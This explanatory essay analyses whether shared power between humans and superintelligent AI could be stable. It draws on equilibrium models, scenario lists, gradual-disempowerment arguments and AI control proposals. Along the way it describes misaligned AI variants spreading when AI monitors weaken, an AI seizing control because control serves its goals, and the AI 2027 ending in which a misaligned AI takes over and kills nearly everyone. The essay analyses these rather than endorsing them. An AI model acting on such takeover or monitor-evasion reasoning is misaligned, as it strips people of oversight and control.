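# Whether humans and superintelligent AI can share power stably

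## What it means for shared power to be stable

Superintelligence is AI that outperforms the best humans at practically every intellectual task. Writers on AI disagree about whether people could share control of society with it for long if companies build it. In *Being Against Handoverism* (December 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, concluded that every alternative to letting AIs take charge was either something worse or "severely unstable and would fall apart", except not building superintelligent AI in the first place.

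Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, defines "handoverism", a new word for an older idea, as the belief that humanity should hand control to an all-powerful AI, which would then decide the future of the species. Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, says he does not hold this belief. Many who accept it do so without enthusiasm. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes an employee of a large AI lab who said that rule by AI was not his preferred outcome, but that he could see no other option once superintelligence exists. If shared power could last, there would be another option, so it matters what "unstable" means and whether shared power would be unstable.

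### Power and the human share

Intellectual superiority is different from power, since a system could outthink every scientist and strategist while owning nothing and commanding nobody. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter definition of superintelligence, as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic and military ones. A definition limited to intellectual ability suits a discussion of power better, because the stricter one already settles much of the question of who holds power.

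Power over society's direction is the ability to set the aims of governments, firms and other institutions, and to change them later. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes disempowered humans as no longer able to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), which treats AI as a centre of power beside the state, enterprises and the people, lists economic, epistemic, narrative, authoritative and physical forms of power. Epistemic power works through research institutions and databases, and narrative power through media and social platforms. AI's power is currently most obvious in these two forms.

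The human share is the portion of power over society's direction that humans hold, from none to all. In a mixed arrangement, both humans and AI hold real power of this kind. Delegating decisions to AI does not by itself create a mixed arrangement. Mowshowitz remarks that his AI coding assistant makes decisions while he writes, but he can overrule it or switch it off. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats human influence as people's practical ability to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI. The paper represents this influence as a number between 0 and 1, but warns that the number is a rough guide and not a calibrated measurement. The number also doesn't show how influence is divided among people, so a tiny group ruling everyone else through obedient AI might score as high as a democracy.

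### A model with one variable

A small equation is enough to give the vocabulary of stability exact meanings. Let x be the human share, so that x = 1 is full human control and x = 0 is full AI dominance, and suppose that its rate of change depends only on its present value:

dx/dt = k · x(1 − x)(x − a)

The positive number k sets the speed of change, and a is a share between 0 and 1. The factor x(1 − x) is zero when x is 0 or 1, so change is very slow when one side holds nearly all the power. Between those values the factor is positive, so the direction of change depends on the sign of x − a. The human share x grows when it is above a and shrinks when it is below a.

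Without a disturbance, the human share of power x stays constant at 0, a and 1. A stable equilibrium is a state to which a system returns after a small push. Both 0 and 1 are stable equilibria here, so if humans hold all the power and lose a little, x climbs back to 1. The share a is a knife-edge, a balanced state from which any small push grows. An attractor is a state, or set of states, toward which a system moves from a range of starting points, and that range is its basin of attraction. The Santa Fe Institute's glossary entry for *basin of attraction* compares it with a drainage basin, in which all surface water flows toward the lowest point. In this model, every share below a moves toward AI dominance and every share above it moves toward full human control, so a is the boundary between the two basins.

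Now reverse the last factor:

dx/dt = k · x(1 − x)(a − x)

The human share now falls when it is above a and rises when it is below a, so a becomes a stable equilibrium. Its basin of attraction includes every share strictly between 0 and 1. Shares of 0 and 1 are still equilibria, but even the smallest push away from them grows.

Suppose a = 0.5, k = 1 per year, and humans start at 0.49, one percentage point short of the balance.

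| Years | Human share, last factor x − a | Human share, last factor a − x |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.490 | 0.490 |
| 5 | 0.465 | 0.497 |
| 10 | 0.382 | 0.499 |
| 15 | 0.176 | 0.500 |
| 20 | 0.026 | 0.500 |

In the tipping version, the human share starts at 0.49 and falls by less than a third of a percentage point in the first year, so an observer might think the arrangement is stable. But the gap to 0.5 doubles roughly every three years, and after two decades humans have almost no share left. If they had started at 0.51, they would have ended with full control. In the settling version, the human share returns to 0.5 even after much larger losses. If it drops to 0.10, it recovers to 0.40 in about seven and a half years.

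The equation only illustrates the terms and is not a forecast. Nobody has measured k or a for humans and AI, and the equation leaves out chance, changing technology and differences among people. It also reduces several kinds of power to one number.

The equation is standard in evolutionary game theory, where x is the fraction of a population that follows one of two strategies. *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (Traulsen and Hauert, 2008) calls the tipping version bistability, which arises when each strategy does better than the other where it is common. It calls the settling version coexistence, which arises when each does better where it is rare. It also describes dominance, in which one strategy does better whatever the mixture and there is no balance point between the ends. The tipping version turns into dominance if a is 1 or more, because x − a is then negative everywhere between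 the ends, so the human share falls from any starting point there, even 0.99. Some pessimistic views of shared power are closer to dominance than to bistability, since they hold that there is no balance point.

### What sets the sign

The dispute over mixed arrangements is mostly about which forces set the sign of that last factor. If a loss of human power makes the next loss easier, the arrangement is unstable. Kulveit and colleagues describe a force of this sort. Companies that replace workers with AI grow richer, then use the money to win policies and public attitudes that favour more replacement, which makes them richer still. If a loss of human power instead leads to something that returns power to humans, the arrangement is stable.

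Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, get both results from one framework. They model families of AI systems that compete to reproduce, and humans who repair those systems after failures. If AI cannot repair itself, a shrinking human population weakens the AI too. The AI's harmful influence then fades, and under their assumptions AI cannot drive human numbers to zero. If AI can grow without people, a smaller human population has less capacity for repair, so AI families have less reason to behave in ways that help humans. This can speed up the human decline. The model tracks the number of humans, not their share of power, so the result applies to shared power only by analogy. Still, it shows how AI's dependence on humans can determine whether a feedback limits human decline or speeds it up.

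Economists had a similar argument about growth. Robert Solow recalled in his Nobel lecture that Roy Harrod had thought steady growth a very unstable equilibrium, in which "any little departure from it would be magnified indefinitely". *Solow's Harrod* (Halsmayer and Hoover, 2013) traces both the term "knife-edge" and the solution to the problem to a paper Solow published in 1956. Solow attributed the instability to Harrod's assumption that production uses capital and labour in fixed proportions. If the proportions can vary, prices correct the deviations. This one assumption determined whether capitalism appeared to correct itself or seemed bound to swing between slump and labour shortage.

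In one recent model of AI the sign can be worked out from the mechanism. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, considers a population of AI variants. Aligned variants, meaning those that care about human welfare, leave humans a share s of resources, and misaligned variants keep everything. Monitors catch a misaligned variant with probability q and remove a fraction σ of its resources, and each variant multiplies in proportion to what it keeps. Misaligned variants therefore spread when s is greater than σq. Suppose next that the monitors are themselves AIs from the same population, so that detection weakens as misalignment spreads: q = q₀(1 − z), where z is the misaligned fraction. Written as a rate of change, with growth equal to the resources kept, this becomes

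dz/dt = σq₀ · z(1 − z)(z − z†), where z† = 1 − s/(σq₀)

In this version of the model, misaligned variants die out if their share of the population starts below a tipping point, z†, and take over if it starts above. If aligned variants leave humans a tenth of resources, a caught variant loses everything, and monitors catch half of the offenders when misalignment is rare, then z† is 0.8. If the monitors come from outside the population, q stays constant and there is no tipping point, because one type wins from every starting point.

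The strength of a feedback matters as well as its direction. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (2026) applies the same form of equation to the spread of AI use rather than to power, and adds a rate at which people spontaneously start or stop using AI. Two stable levels of adoption, with an unstable one between them, can exist only if the self-reinforcing effect is more than eight times as strong as the spontaneous switching. Below that ratio, there is a single stable level. Because of the spontaneous switching, adoption also never settles at zero or 100%.

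Some models assume the conditions that make coexistence stable. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026) proves that coexistence has exactly one equilibrium if a certain matrix is positive definite, meaning that restraining effects outweigh reinforcing ones in every direction. The mathematics is sound, but the theorem cannot persuade sceptics about shared power, because they would deny that condition.

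### Balance, recovery and duration

People who call shared power unstable may mean any of three things. The first is that there is no mixed arrangement at which the forces on either side cancel. The second is that shared power would not recover after a shock such as a war, an invention or a bad election. The third is that it would not last long enough to matter to the people living under it.

The answers can differ, since a knife-edge is balanced but does not recover. An arrangement can also be neither balanced nor able to recover and still last a long time, because duration depends on k as well as on the sign. In the tipping version, the fall from 0.49 to 0.40 takes about nine years if k is 1 per year and more than nine hundred if k is 0.01. A stable middle can end if a rare push is large enough to carry the system out of its basin. In Mowshowitz's phrase, "unstable" means that the arrangement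 would not recover and "severely" suggests that it would end soon, and each claim needs its own evidence.

Rising AI capability may move the balance point itself. Suppose the settling version is right but a slides from 0.5 toward 0.05 as AI comes to need people less. Power would return to a after every small push, but humans would still lose nearly everything. Mohseni's thesis partly concerns this problem. He counts a mutually beneficial relationship as persisting only if it stays beneficial at every point on a path of increasing capability, a stricter test than recovery from a push. He separately asks whether rare, less aligned variants could invade a population of aligned AIs.

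Stability also does not make an arrangement good. A division of power that stays at a human share of 0.02 is stable, but few people would want it. Lo and Zhao similarly treat whether alignment emerges, whether it persists and whether it is sufficient for human survival as "distinct questions". In their model, natural selection can favour some helpful behaviour by AI, and keep favouring it, at levels too low to prevent human extinction.

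Ecologists ran into the same confusion about what "stability" means decades ago. Grimm and Wissel, in *Babel, or the ecological stability discussions*, collected 163 definitions of 70 stability concepts. Their checklist for any claim about stability includes the variable of interest, the level of description, the reference state, the disturbance, and the scales of space and time. People who claim that shared power is unstable seldom specify all of these. It matters a good deal whether the variable is wealth or military force, and whether the disturbance is a market slump or a coup.

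### Five views of the middle

Mowshowitz and others hold that every mixed arrangement ends in either full human control or full AI dominance. A second group thinks mutual dependence could keep shared power stable, an idea that Lo and Zhao trace to Samuel Butler, who suggested in 1863 that machines might treat people kindly because their existence would depend on ours. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, whose proposal Mohseni summarises and disputes, rely on trade and law. They argue that AIs with rights to make contracts and hold property could gain more from continued dealings with humans than from robbing them. Others expect safety from many AIs checking one another. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, in Mowshowitz's account, wants aligned AIs to stay far enough ahead of misaligned ones to keep them from becoming able to endanger the world. In the remaining view, stability depends on an AI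 that could take full control choosing not to.

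## How lists of future scenarios judge the middle

Writers were listing the worlds that superintelligence might produce well before anyone coined the word "handoverism". Anyone who writes such a list has to decide whether shared power, the middle case, is an outcome in its own right or a stage on the way to one, even if they never discuss stability.

### Tegmark's twelve scenarios

The physicist Max Tegmark set out twelve scenarios in his book *Life 3.0* (2017). Conn (2017), in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*, summarises each in a sentence or two for the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded. In three of them nobody builds superintelligence, because a human surveillance state bans the research ("1984"), society returns to a life like that of the Amish ("reversion"), or humanity destroys itself first. In another four, AI rules or replaces people, as a benevolent dictator, a conqueror,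 a zookeeper that keeps a few humans, or a "descendant" that lets humanity die out gracefully. The other five are candidates for a middle in which humans and AI share power.

In **libertarian utopia**, humans, cyborgs, uploads (human minds running on computers) and superintelligences live together peacefully because of property rights. This is a mixed arrangement, since people and AIs both own things and decide what to do with them. **Egalitarian utopia** replaces property with a guaranteed income, but it includes only humans, cyborgs and uploads, with no superintelligence. In the book, Tegmark doubts that this world would last, because technical progress would sooner or later produce a superintelligence and turn it into one of the other scenarios.

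The **gatekeeper** is a superintelligence whose only goal is to prevent the creation of another superintelligence while interfering as little as possible. People run everything else, with the help of robots slightly less intelligent than themselves. Conn adds that technological progress would be "forever stymied". This depends on the gatekeeper's goal never changing, and whether that can be ensured is part of the wider question of how an AI could limit itself.

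A **protector god** is an all-powerful AI that hides and intervenes only in ways that preserve people's feeling of control over their destiny. People could have that feeling with almost any share of control. If the AI quietly reverses every important decision it dislikes, the human share is close to zero, although people believe it is close to one. If it acts only to avert disasters, people really do set the aims of their institutions, but only as long as the AI lets them.

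In the **enslaved god** scenario, humans confine a superintelligence and use it to produce technology and wealth. As long as the confinement works, humans hold all the power, so this is full human control rather than a middle case. According to Conn's summary, the outcome depends on whether the controllers are good or bad, which is a separate question from whether they would stay in control.

According to a reader's notes on *Life 3.0* at sive.rs, Tegmark's general test for whether an arrangement of power lasts is the Nash equilibrium, a situation in which any party would be worse off if it changed its strategy. A group may hand some power to a higher level that punishes cheats, as citizens do with a government. The hierarchy remains stable only if the equilibrium also holds between the levels. For example, citizens who get too little in return for obeying may overthrow the government.

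Libertarian utopia passes this test only if a superintelligence would lose by seizing human property. Property rights alone cannot guarantee that, because they are only as strong as whatever deters people and machines from violating them. The scenario therefore assumes the condition it needs to pass the test.

The human share of wealth could also shrink without anyone violating property rights. Tegmark points out that if the law lets self-driving cars hold insurance, it might let machines own money too, and that AIs which invest better than people could come to own most of the economy. Suppose humans own 90% of all wealth and AIs own 10%, both reinvest everything, and human wealth grows at 3% a year while AI wealth grows at 10%. AIs would own half of all wealth after about 33 years, and humans would own little more than 1% after a century.

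Tegmark's test is also weaker than the previous section's definition of stability, because an arrangement can pass the test and still collapse after a small push. In the tipping version of that section's equation, both strategies do equally well at the balance point. Nobody gains by switching, so the balance point is a Nash equilibrium even though it is unstable.

He applies the test to world order. According to the sive.rs notes, he thinks competing nations and companies are now in one Nash equilibrium, but technology has advanced far enough that a world with a single centre of power would "probably" be stable too. A fast rise in AI capability would make it easier for one party to take over, while a slow rise would make many competing players more likely. On this view, more than one arrangement can last, and which one the world gets depends on the path taken. However, a world with many competing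 players might still be one where humans have no real power.

Tegmark's clearest argument about stability concerns the worlds without superintelligence. If only some nations give up a transformative technology, the ones that keep it slowly gain enough wealth and power to take over. He concludes that only a global totalitarian state could enforce a broad renunciation. This is a reason to doubt that "reversion" would last without enforcement, and it explains why "1984" might last. It is also a reason to build a gatekeeper, which would enforce the renunciation without running the rest of society.

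### A tree without a middle branch

In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2026), the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner sort possible futures by a series of yes-or-no questions. They ask how much risk of catastrophe a benevolent planner would accept in exchange for faster growth, so they need a short list of outcomes, each with a probability and a level of welfare. "P(doom)" is common shorthand for the probability that AI causes human extinction, but they also count permanent disempowerment as doom.

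Their tree has four forks:

1. Transformative AI arrives, with probability p₁. This is AI that lets unaided machines do every economically valuable task better than humans.
2. The AI takes over, with probability p₂. AI then makes the most important decisions, and humans can no longer interfere.
3. The AI's goals conflict with human flourishing, with probability p₃.
4. If the goals start out right, the AI later fails to correct them when circumstances change, with probability p₄.

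Doom can follow from bad goals at the start or from good goals that go wrong later, which gives

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If both outcomes at every fork are equally likely, there is a 50% chance that transformative AI does not arrive, a 25% chance that it arrives but does not take over, and an 18.75% chance of doom. The remaining 6.25% is "cornucopia", in which a well-meaning AI runs a fast-growing economy for people's benefit.

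The tree has no separate branch for mixed arrangements. Takeover means that humans can no longer interfere, so any world where they still can is on the "no takeover" branch. That branch includes both a world in which people direct nearly everything and one in which they can only occasionally block a decision. The tree assigns the whole branch no existential risk from AI, but if takeover becomes more likely as the human share of power shrinks, the second world is in much more danger than the first. The tree does divide worlds after takeover by human welfare, so cornucopia and doom are separate branches even though AI makes the decisions in both.

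Growiec and Prettner are more pessimistic about the "no takeover" branch in their text than in their tree. They argue that human decisions would become a bottleneck. For example, if a project needs 50 hours of work and 10 hours of human decisions, AI that does the work instantly makes the project six times as fast, and only handing over the decisions could speed it up further. Firms that insist on human judgement would then lose to firms that do not, and the same pressure would act on armies and whole economies. Because someone could always gain by removing people, they conclude that keeping humans in the loop is "unsustainable over a longer time frame".

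The bottleneck is well grounded in the paper's growth model, where output cannot take off while an essential task depends on human labour. Human control therefore means lost output, but the model does not show that people would refuse to accept that loss. Concluding that human control would end also requires competition that nobody can restrain. The paper supports that step with a paragraph of reasoning and references to earlier work, but the model has no equation for it. The reader supplies the takeover probability p₂. The paper's illustrative values range from 0.01, in a row that matches the computer scientist Yann LeCun's very low estimate of doom, to 1, in a row that matches the estimate of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects superintelligence to kill everyone. The paper warns readers not to attribute these values to the people named.

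If the pessimistic text is right, p₂, the chance of takeover, must rise with the length of time in question. The paper that uses p₂ states that its probabilities need a time horizon but gives none for its illustrative values. In the row that matches Amodei's estimate, transformative AI is certain, p₂ and p₃ are both 0.3, and p₄ is 0.5, which puts p(doom) at about 20%. If 0.3 is the chance of takeover within twenty years and the yearly chance stays the same, then over a century p₂ would be 0.83 and p(doom) would be 54%. Much of the apparent safety in that row comes from the 70% chance of no takeover, which should disappear over time according to the pessimistic text.

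Growiec and Prettner also reject a middle outcome based on rival AIs. Because software can be copied perfectly at no cost, they expect a small lead in intelligence to grow through more computing power and self-improvement until one AI probably dominates. They add in a footnote that a lasting balance among several AIs would also leave people badly off, but they cite earlier work for this and give no mechanism.

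### Partial control as a stage

Growiec (2026), in *On visions of a good future for humanity*, describes the middle more directly. He asks what a good future could look like in a world that a superintelligence controls, so he takes that end state as given. He imagines that during the transition AI might at first leave people free to decide in areas that matter less to it and later narrow that freedom. The loss of control might begin as partial and voluntary, then suddenly become permanent and coercive. He introduces each possibility with "perhaps" and does not estimate how long the partial stage might last.

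He reasons from a theory of human power. When decision-makers are about equally strong, they get stuck in outcomes nobody wants, such as the exhaustion of a shared resource. When they differ in strength, hierarchies "inevitably" emerge and the strong impose their will. An AI more capable than whole firms and societies would end up at the top. He thinks it would seek that position, since controlling one's environment helps with almost any goal.

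The same essay contains the best objection to this. Growiec credits liberal democracy, the welfare state and the rule of law with largely containing both problems, so unequal strength does not always end in domination. His answer is that societies built these institutions slowly, while digital technology is changing too fast for them to adapt. The judgement on shared power therefore depends on whether institutions can keep up with the technology. He makes a plausible case that they are behind, but offers no evidence that they could not catch up if people slowed the technology down.

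### Two endings and five handovers

*AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues published in 2025, has two endings. In the "race" ending, the leading American company keeps going despite signs that its AI is misaligned, and the AI eventually takes over and kills nearly everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, the company steps back and builds an AI it can monitor, and a committee of about ten officials and executives ends up directing superintelligence. "Human control" may therefore mean control by very few people. Neither ending is a settled division of power between people and AI, but this is weak evidence against the middle, because *AI 2027* presents two plausible stories, not a survey of every possible one.

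Alexander, who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, returned to the subject in October 2026 with five forms of handover. Parekh (2026), in *AI: 'Handoverism'*, illustrates them as settings on a slider that starts from today's human control: "Kemalist AI", "President Claude", "Parliament of Angels", "Night Watchman" and "God". The first four names allude to familiar political forms:

- **Kemalist AI:** The Turkish army long saw itself as the guardian of Kemal Atatürk's secular republic and several times removed elected governments. An AI on this pattern would leave politics to people and step in to defend a constitution.
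- **President Claude:** Claude is Anthropic's AI model, so the name points to an AI in a high office with defined powers.
- **Parliament of Angels:** The name suggests several well-meaning AIs that govern by deliberating together.
- **Night Watchman:** Political philosophers use this term for a state that only protects people from violence, theft and fraud.

On this reading, at least the Kemalist and night-watchman forms leave people real power and count as mixed arrangements. A single scale from human to AI control describes them poorly, because how much an AI decides is separate from whether people can remove it. A night-watchman AI would decide less than a president does, but voters can remove a president and might have no way to remove the AI.

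Unlike the others, the fifth form is defended as the best future, not as one that would last. Teslo quotes Alexander's proposal to build a godlike AI, confirm that it is fully aligned, and ask it to "arrange the world as you see fit". Alexander argues that this may best serve people's own interests. Teslo thinks he favours this form, and she doubts that anyone could confirm the alignment. Parekh reports that Alexander distinguishes handoverism from "successionism", the view that AI should replace humans as rulers even at humans' expense.

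### A merger as the only survivor

An argument from evolutionary biology leads to the opposite conclusion from Growiec and Prettner's. It compares five relations between humans and AI: enemies, master and slave, an AI confined to a box, a god with human dependants, and partners that have merged into one system. Enemies fight until one side wins. Owners of enslaved AI have an incentive to give it more initiative, because those who do outcompete the rest. A boxed AI is either useless or influential through its advice, and so no longer contained. Only the merged partners last, like the mitochondria in human cells, which descend from free-living bacteria and can no longer survive alone.

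In this argument, the god scenario counts as a failure for a different reason than the others. A world under one dominant AI might be stable, but people would lose their power to bargain and might eventually lose their place altogether. So the conclusion is that partnership is the only lasting arrangement *in which people still matter*. This is much weaker than claiming that the world will tend toward partnership, and someone who expects AI dominance could accept it.

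The competitive pressure that undermines enslaved AI also threatens the partnership. One suggested safeguard is to require approval from several human-supervised systems before any AI can move money or launch weapons. Each approval takes time, so a rival without the rule would act faster. The biological comparison is also only partly reassuring. Mitochondria have survived for well over a billion years, but with very little power. Human mitochondria keep only 37 of the thousands of genes their ancestors probably had, and the cell nucleus controls most of what they do.

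### The verdicts side by side

For Tegmark's scenarios, the table follows Conn's summaries, except for his doubt about egalitarian utopia.

| Scenario | Who decides | What holds it in place | Verdict on whether it lasts | Argued or asserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tegmark: libertarian utopia | Humans and AIs, as owners | Property rights | Peaceful coexistence | Asserted |
| Tegmark: egalitarian utopia | Humans, cyborgs and uploads | Guaranteed income, no property | Doubtful, since progress leads to superintelligence | Argued |
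| Tegmark: gatekeeper | Humans, except about building superintelligence | The AI's single goal | Lasts for ever | Asserted |
| Tegmark: protector god | A hidden AI, to an unclear extent | The AI's restraint | None | Neither |
| Tegmark: enslaved god | The AI's human controllers | Confinement | None | Neither |
| Tree: no takeover | Humans, perhaps with a small share | Nothing lasting | Unsustainable in the long run | Argued, but not modelled |
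| Tree: takeover | AI | AI's faster growth in ability | Irreversible | Argued briefly |
| Partial loss of control | Humans, where AI cares less | The AI's indifference | May suddenly become total | Asserted as a possibility |
| *AI 2027*: race | AI | Its superior power | An end state | Narrated |
| *AI 2027*: slowdown | A small committee | Oversight of the AI | An end state | Narrated |
| Alexander: God | AI | Its good values | None; judged desirable | Argued as desirable |
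| Merged partnership | Humans and AI together | Mutual dependence | The only lasting form with human agency | Argued by analogy |

Alexander's other four forms are not in the table because their names alone do not reveal what would hold them in place.

### What a list can establish

A list of scenarios can show that a mixed arrangement is conceivable and what it would depend on. The gatekeeper scenario, for instance, disproves the claim that a superintelligence must logically either rule everything or obey, but it does not show that anyone could build a gatekeeper.

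The number of mixed scenarios in a list is not evidence of how likely a mixed outcome is. Tegmark's list has three scenarios that could count as mixed and the tree has none, but this difference comes from how the authors divided the possibilities. Growiec and Prettner could split "no takeover" into ten grades of human influence without learning anything new about the world. For the same reason, the share of bleak scenarios in a list is not an estimate of the risk.

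Most lists also leave out the rates at which one scenario turns into another, and those rates determine which scenarios last. Suppose a list has two scenarios, shared power and AI dominance, and shared power has a 1% chance each year of turning into AI dominance. If AI dominance is permanent, the chance that humans and AI still share power is 37% after a century and keeps falling toward zero. If people instead have a 1% chance each year of regaining their share, the chance of shared power is 57% after a century and levels off at 50%.

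The verdicts that are backed by arguments rely heavily on the premise that whoever holds back loses out to competitors. Tegmark applies it to nations that give up a technology, Growiec and Prettner apply it to firms that keep humans in charge, and the biological argument applies it to owners who keep their AI enslaved. The premise fails if someone can enforce the same limits on every competitor. In Tegmark's list, the enforcers are a surveillance state and a gatekeeper AI, and each would need enough power to police everyone else.

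## The case that every mixed arrangement tips

Kulveit and colleagues use the premise that whoever holds back loses out as part of a longer argument about why institutions have treated people fairly well so far. They fear gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence because AI replaces them step by step, without any coordinated seizure of power. They think this could happen even if every AI did the job its user gave it.

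### Institutions that needed people

Economies, states and cultures mostly give people things they want, and Kulveit and colleagues ask what has kept them doing so. People steer these institutions deliberately by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues put more weight on the fact that none of these institutions could run without human work and thought. Every large society so far has needed people in this way, so people easily overlook how much that need helps keep institutions serving them.

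Pay for labour has made up about 60% of US GDP for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Shops sell coffee that ordinary people can afford because those people earn money, and they earn it because somebody needs their work.

Governments need taxpayers, clerks and soldiers. This gave them a reason to build schools and, in many countries, to widen political rights, because a modern economy requires educated workers and a mass army requires motivated soldiers. Even a totalitarian government depends on police officers who could refuse an order or stand aside during a coup.

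Culture has a weaker safeguard of the same type. An ideology needs living followers, so one that destroys its followers tends to die out. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that this limit did not prevent genocide. They worry that even this limit would disappear once AIs can write, spread and act on ideas without human followers.

### Replacement under competition

Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to do the rest. A calculator does arithmetic, but somebody still has to decide what to calculate. If AI can make that decision too, displaced workers have no harder job to move into.

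Firms would have strong reasons to replace human workers with AI. A company can copy an AI for the cost of the computing power, while a human expert takes years to train. Employers of people must also obey minimum-wage and safety laws and pay social security contributions, and few such rules apply to AI. The shift could begin before AI is good enough to do a job. Students who expect AI to take over a profession have less reason to train for it, and the resulting shortage of trained people makes AI more attractive to employers.

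Governments face similar pressure from rival states that automate their armies and administrations. Rulers may also prefer AI officials, which take no bribes and build no power bases of their own as long as the rulers can control them. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that those who resist replacing people with AI will eventually lose their place to those who accept it.

People could grow richer while losing power to AI. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people live well on dividends or state benefits while a growing part of the economy serves purposes that no human chose. In absolute disempowerment, the harsher version, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until some people cannot afford necessities. Rising wages would not be a reliable sign of safety in either case. In one simplified trajectory from Kulveit and colleagues, wages climb at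 first and then collapse before automation is complete.

### A state that lives on AI profits

The tax system is a clear example of how one loss could lead to another. Most governments raise much of their money from people's work and spending. As AI does more of the work, more of the revenue comes from the profits of companies that use AI. The government then gains less from good schools, fair courts and a healthy population. If it neglects these, people earn less, pay less tax and matter even less to the budget.

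Invented numbers help separate the parts of this loop. Suppose people supply 90% of a state's revenue and AI profits supply 10%. Tax from people grows by 1% a year and tax from AI profits by 10%. Public services cost a tenth of all revenue. Without those services, tax from people would shrink by 3% a year, and after five or six years it would be about a fifth lower than with them.

A government that looks that far ahead and cares only about money keeps the services while people supply more than about half of its revenue. When people supply 90%, neglect would cost it 18% of revenue to save 10%. When they supply 20%, neglect would cost only 4%. The table compares a government that always keeps the services with one that drops them as soon as they stop paying for themselves, which happens after nearly 26 years.

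| Year | People's share of revenue, services kept | People's share of revenue, services dropped |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 10 | 79% | 79% |
| 20 | 62% | 62% |
| 30 | 41% | 37% |
| 40 | 23% | 14% |
| 50 | 11% | 5% |

The loop speeds up the decline, but most of the decline would happen without it, because AI revenue grows faster than human revenue throughout. Even a government that never neglected anyone would get only about a ninth of its revenue from people after fifty years.

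Taxing AI profits to pay everyone an income would protect living standards, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that it could weaken citizens politically. The government would no longer have to bargain with them for tax revenue and could threaten to stop their payments. Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI to make police and armies less dependent on human recruits, so citizens could lose the power to revolt at about the same time as the power to withhold taxes.

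The best real-world evidence for this loop comes from rentier states, which are funded largely by income such as oil revenue. Their rulers tend to answer less to citizens and can buy the loyalty of elites and the army. Norway doesn't fit a simple version of the theory, since it was a democracy when it found large oil reserves in 1969 and has remained one. But Norway still needs its people to work, administer and defend the country, so its experience can't show what happens when a state doesn't need its people for any of this.

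### Drift or knife-edge

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the channels through which institutions correct each other, as when governments regulate markets and public opinion restrains governments, can also spread harm. The tobacco industry used its wealth for decades to influence both laws and attitudes to smoking. Companies that profit from AI could likewise use their wealth to block any rule that would bind every competitor.

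Using one institution to protect another can also shift the danger. If the state controls AI-made culture to protect citizens, it gains power over what they know about the state. If voters instead get more power over the state, anyone who can use AI to shape their opinions also gains influence over the state.

These steps support different conclusions about stability:

| Step in the argument | What it implies for the human share |
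|---|---|
| Institutions served people because they needed them | Nothing about the future by itself |
| AI keeps improving at work that people do | It falls from every starting point |
| Those who hold out lose to those who do not | It falls, and no single firm or state can stop the fall |
| Lost economic power becomes lost political power | It falls faster as the losses grow |
| People who still hold most of the power use it to gain more | It rises above some level, so that level is a knife-edge |

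Kulveit and colleagues argue for every step except the last, which a knife-edge requires. In the example of the state, suppose that tax from AI profits grew by only 0.5% a year. If people's share of revenue were above half, it would climb, because the government would keep the services and tax from people would grow by 1%. If it were below half, the government would drop the services and the share would fall, so the halfway point would be a knife-edge. With tax from AI profits growing by 10%, people's share falls from every starting point, so this is a case of dominance, with no balance point.

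A drift of power toward AI explains why shared power might end in full AI dominance, but not why it must end in either that or full human control. Even a world where people held 99% of the power would drift toward AI, so full human control would last only if something stopped the drift, such as a ban on superintelligence or an early clampdown by people who feared losing their position.

### The slow chief executive

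Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the non-profit Future of Life Institute, proposes another source of drift besides competition. In *Control Inversion* (2025), he argues that a much faster and more capable system would absorb authority from people even if it were obedient. His main illustration is a human chief executive whose company runs fifty times faster than she does.

If a company's staff lived fifty times faster than its boss, a decision that took her ten minutes would keep them waiting for more than eight hours of their time. While she slept for eight hours, they would live through more than sixteen days. She could make only 48 ten-minute decisions in an eight-hour working day, and so only 48 for every fifty days the company experienced. Even staff who sincerely wanted her to succeed would start to work around her, asking for broad permissions in advance and sending her only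 a few questions, already summarised. She would lose most of her influence, even though she kept her title and no one rebelled.

Aguirre defines meaningful human control by five abilities: to understand the system, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. The slow executive would lose these abilities at different rates. She would stop understanding the company almost at once, and could override only the decisions that reached her. She could still close the company, but she would have to know when, and she would lose everything it did for her.

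Ashby's law of requisite variety, a result from control theory, supports the same conclusion. It holds, roughly, that a controller needs as many possible responses as the controlled system has ways of going wrong. Aguirre exaggerates the mismatch between human overseers and a superintelligent AI by asking readers to imagine being an AI that is loyal to a potted fern. The fern has left some notes and can answer one question a week. The AI would have to make nearly every judgement itself, however much it wanted to obey.

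The executive could be given assistants who work at the company's speed and report only to her, but Aguirre doubts that loyalty would survive a chain of delegation. He imagines a fern that persuades a first-grade pupil to care for it. The pupil writes instructions for a second-grader, who writes some for a third-grader, and so on up to the head of General Motors. The company would serve the fern only as far as its head, board and shareholders happened to care about ferns. This assumes that some loyalty is lost along the way. The central technical question about using AI to supervise stronger AI is whether that loss is inevitable, and the story does not settle it.

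The factor of fifty is also a choice, and some decisions do not need speed. Voters choose a government every few years, while officials make thousands of decisions a day in between. If people only had to set broad aims and replace AIs that ignored them, they could be slow and still hold real power. But they would learn about the results mostly from the AIs they were judging. Aguirre accepts that controlled superintelligence might be possible in theory, if engineers could prove mathematically that the systems were safe and expanded their abilities gradually. He thinks this would require an almost complete reversal of how companies now develop AI.

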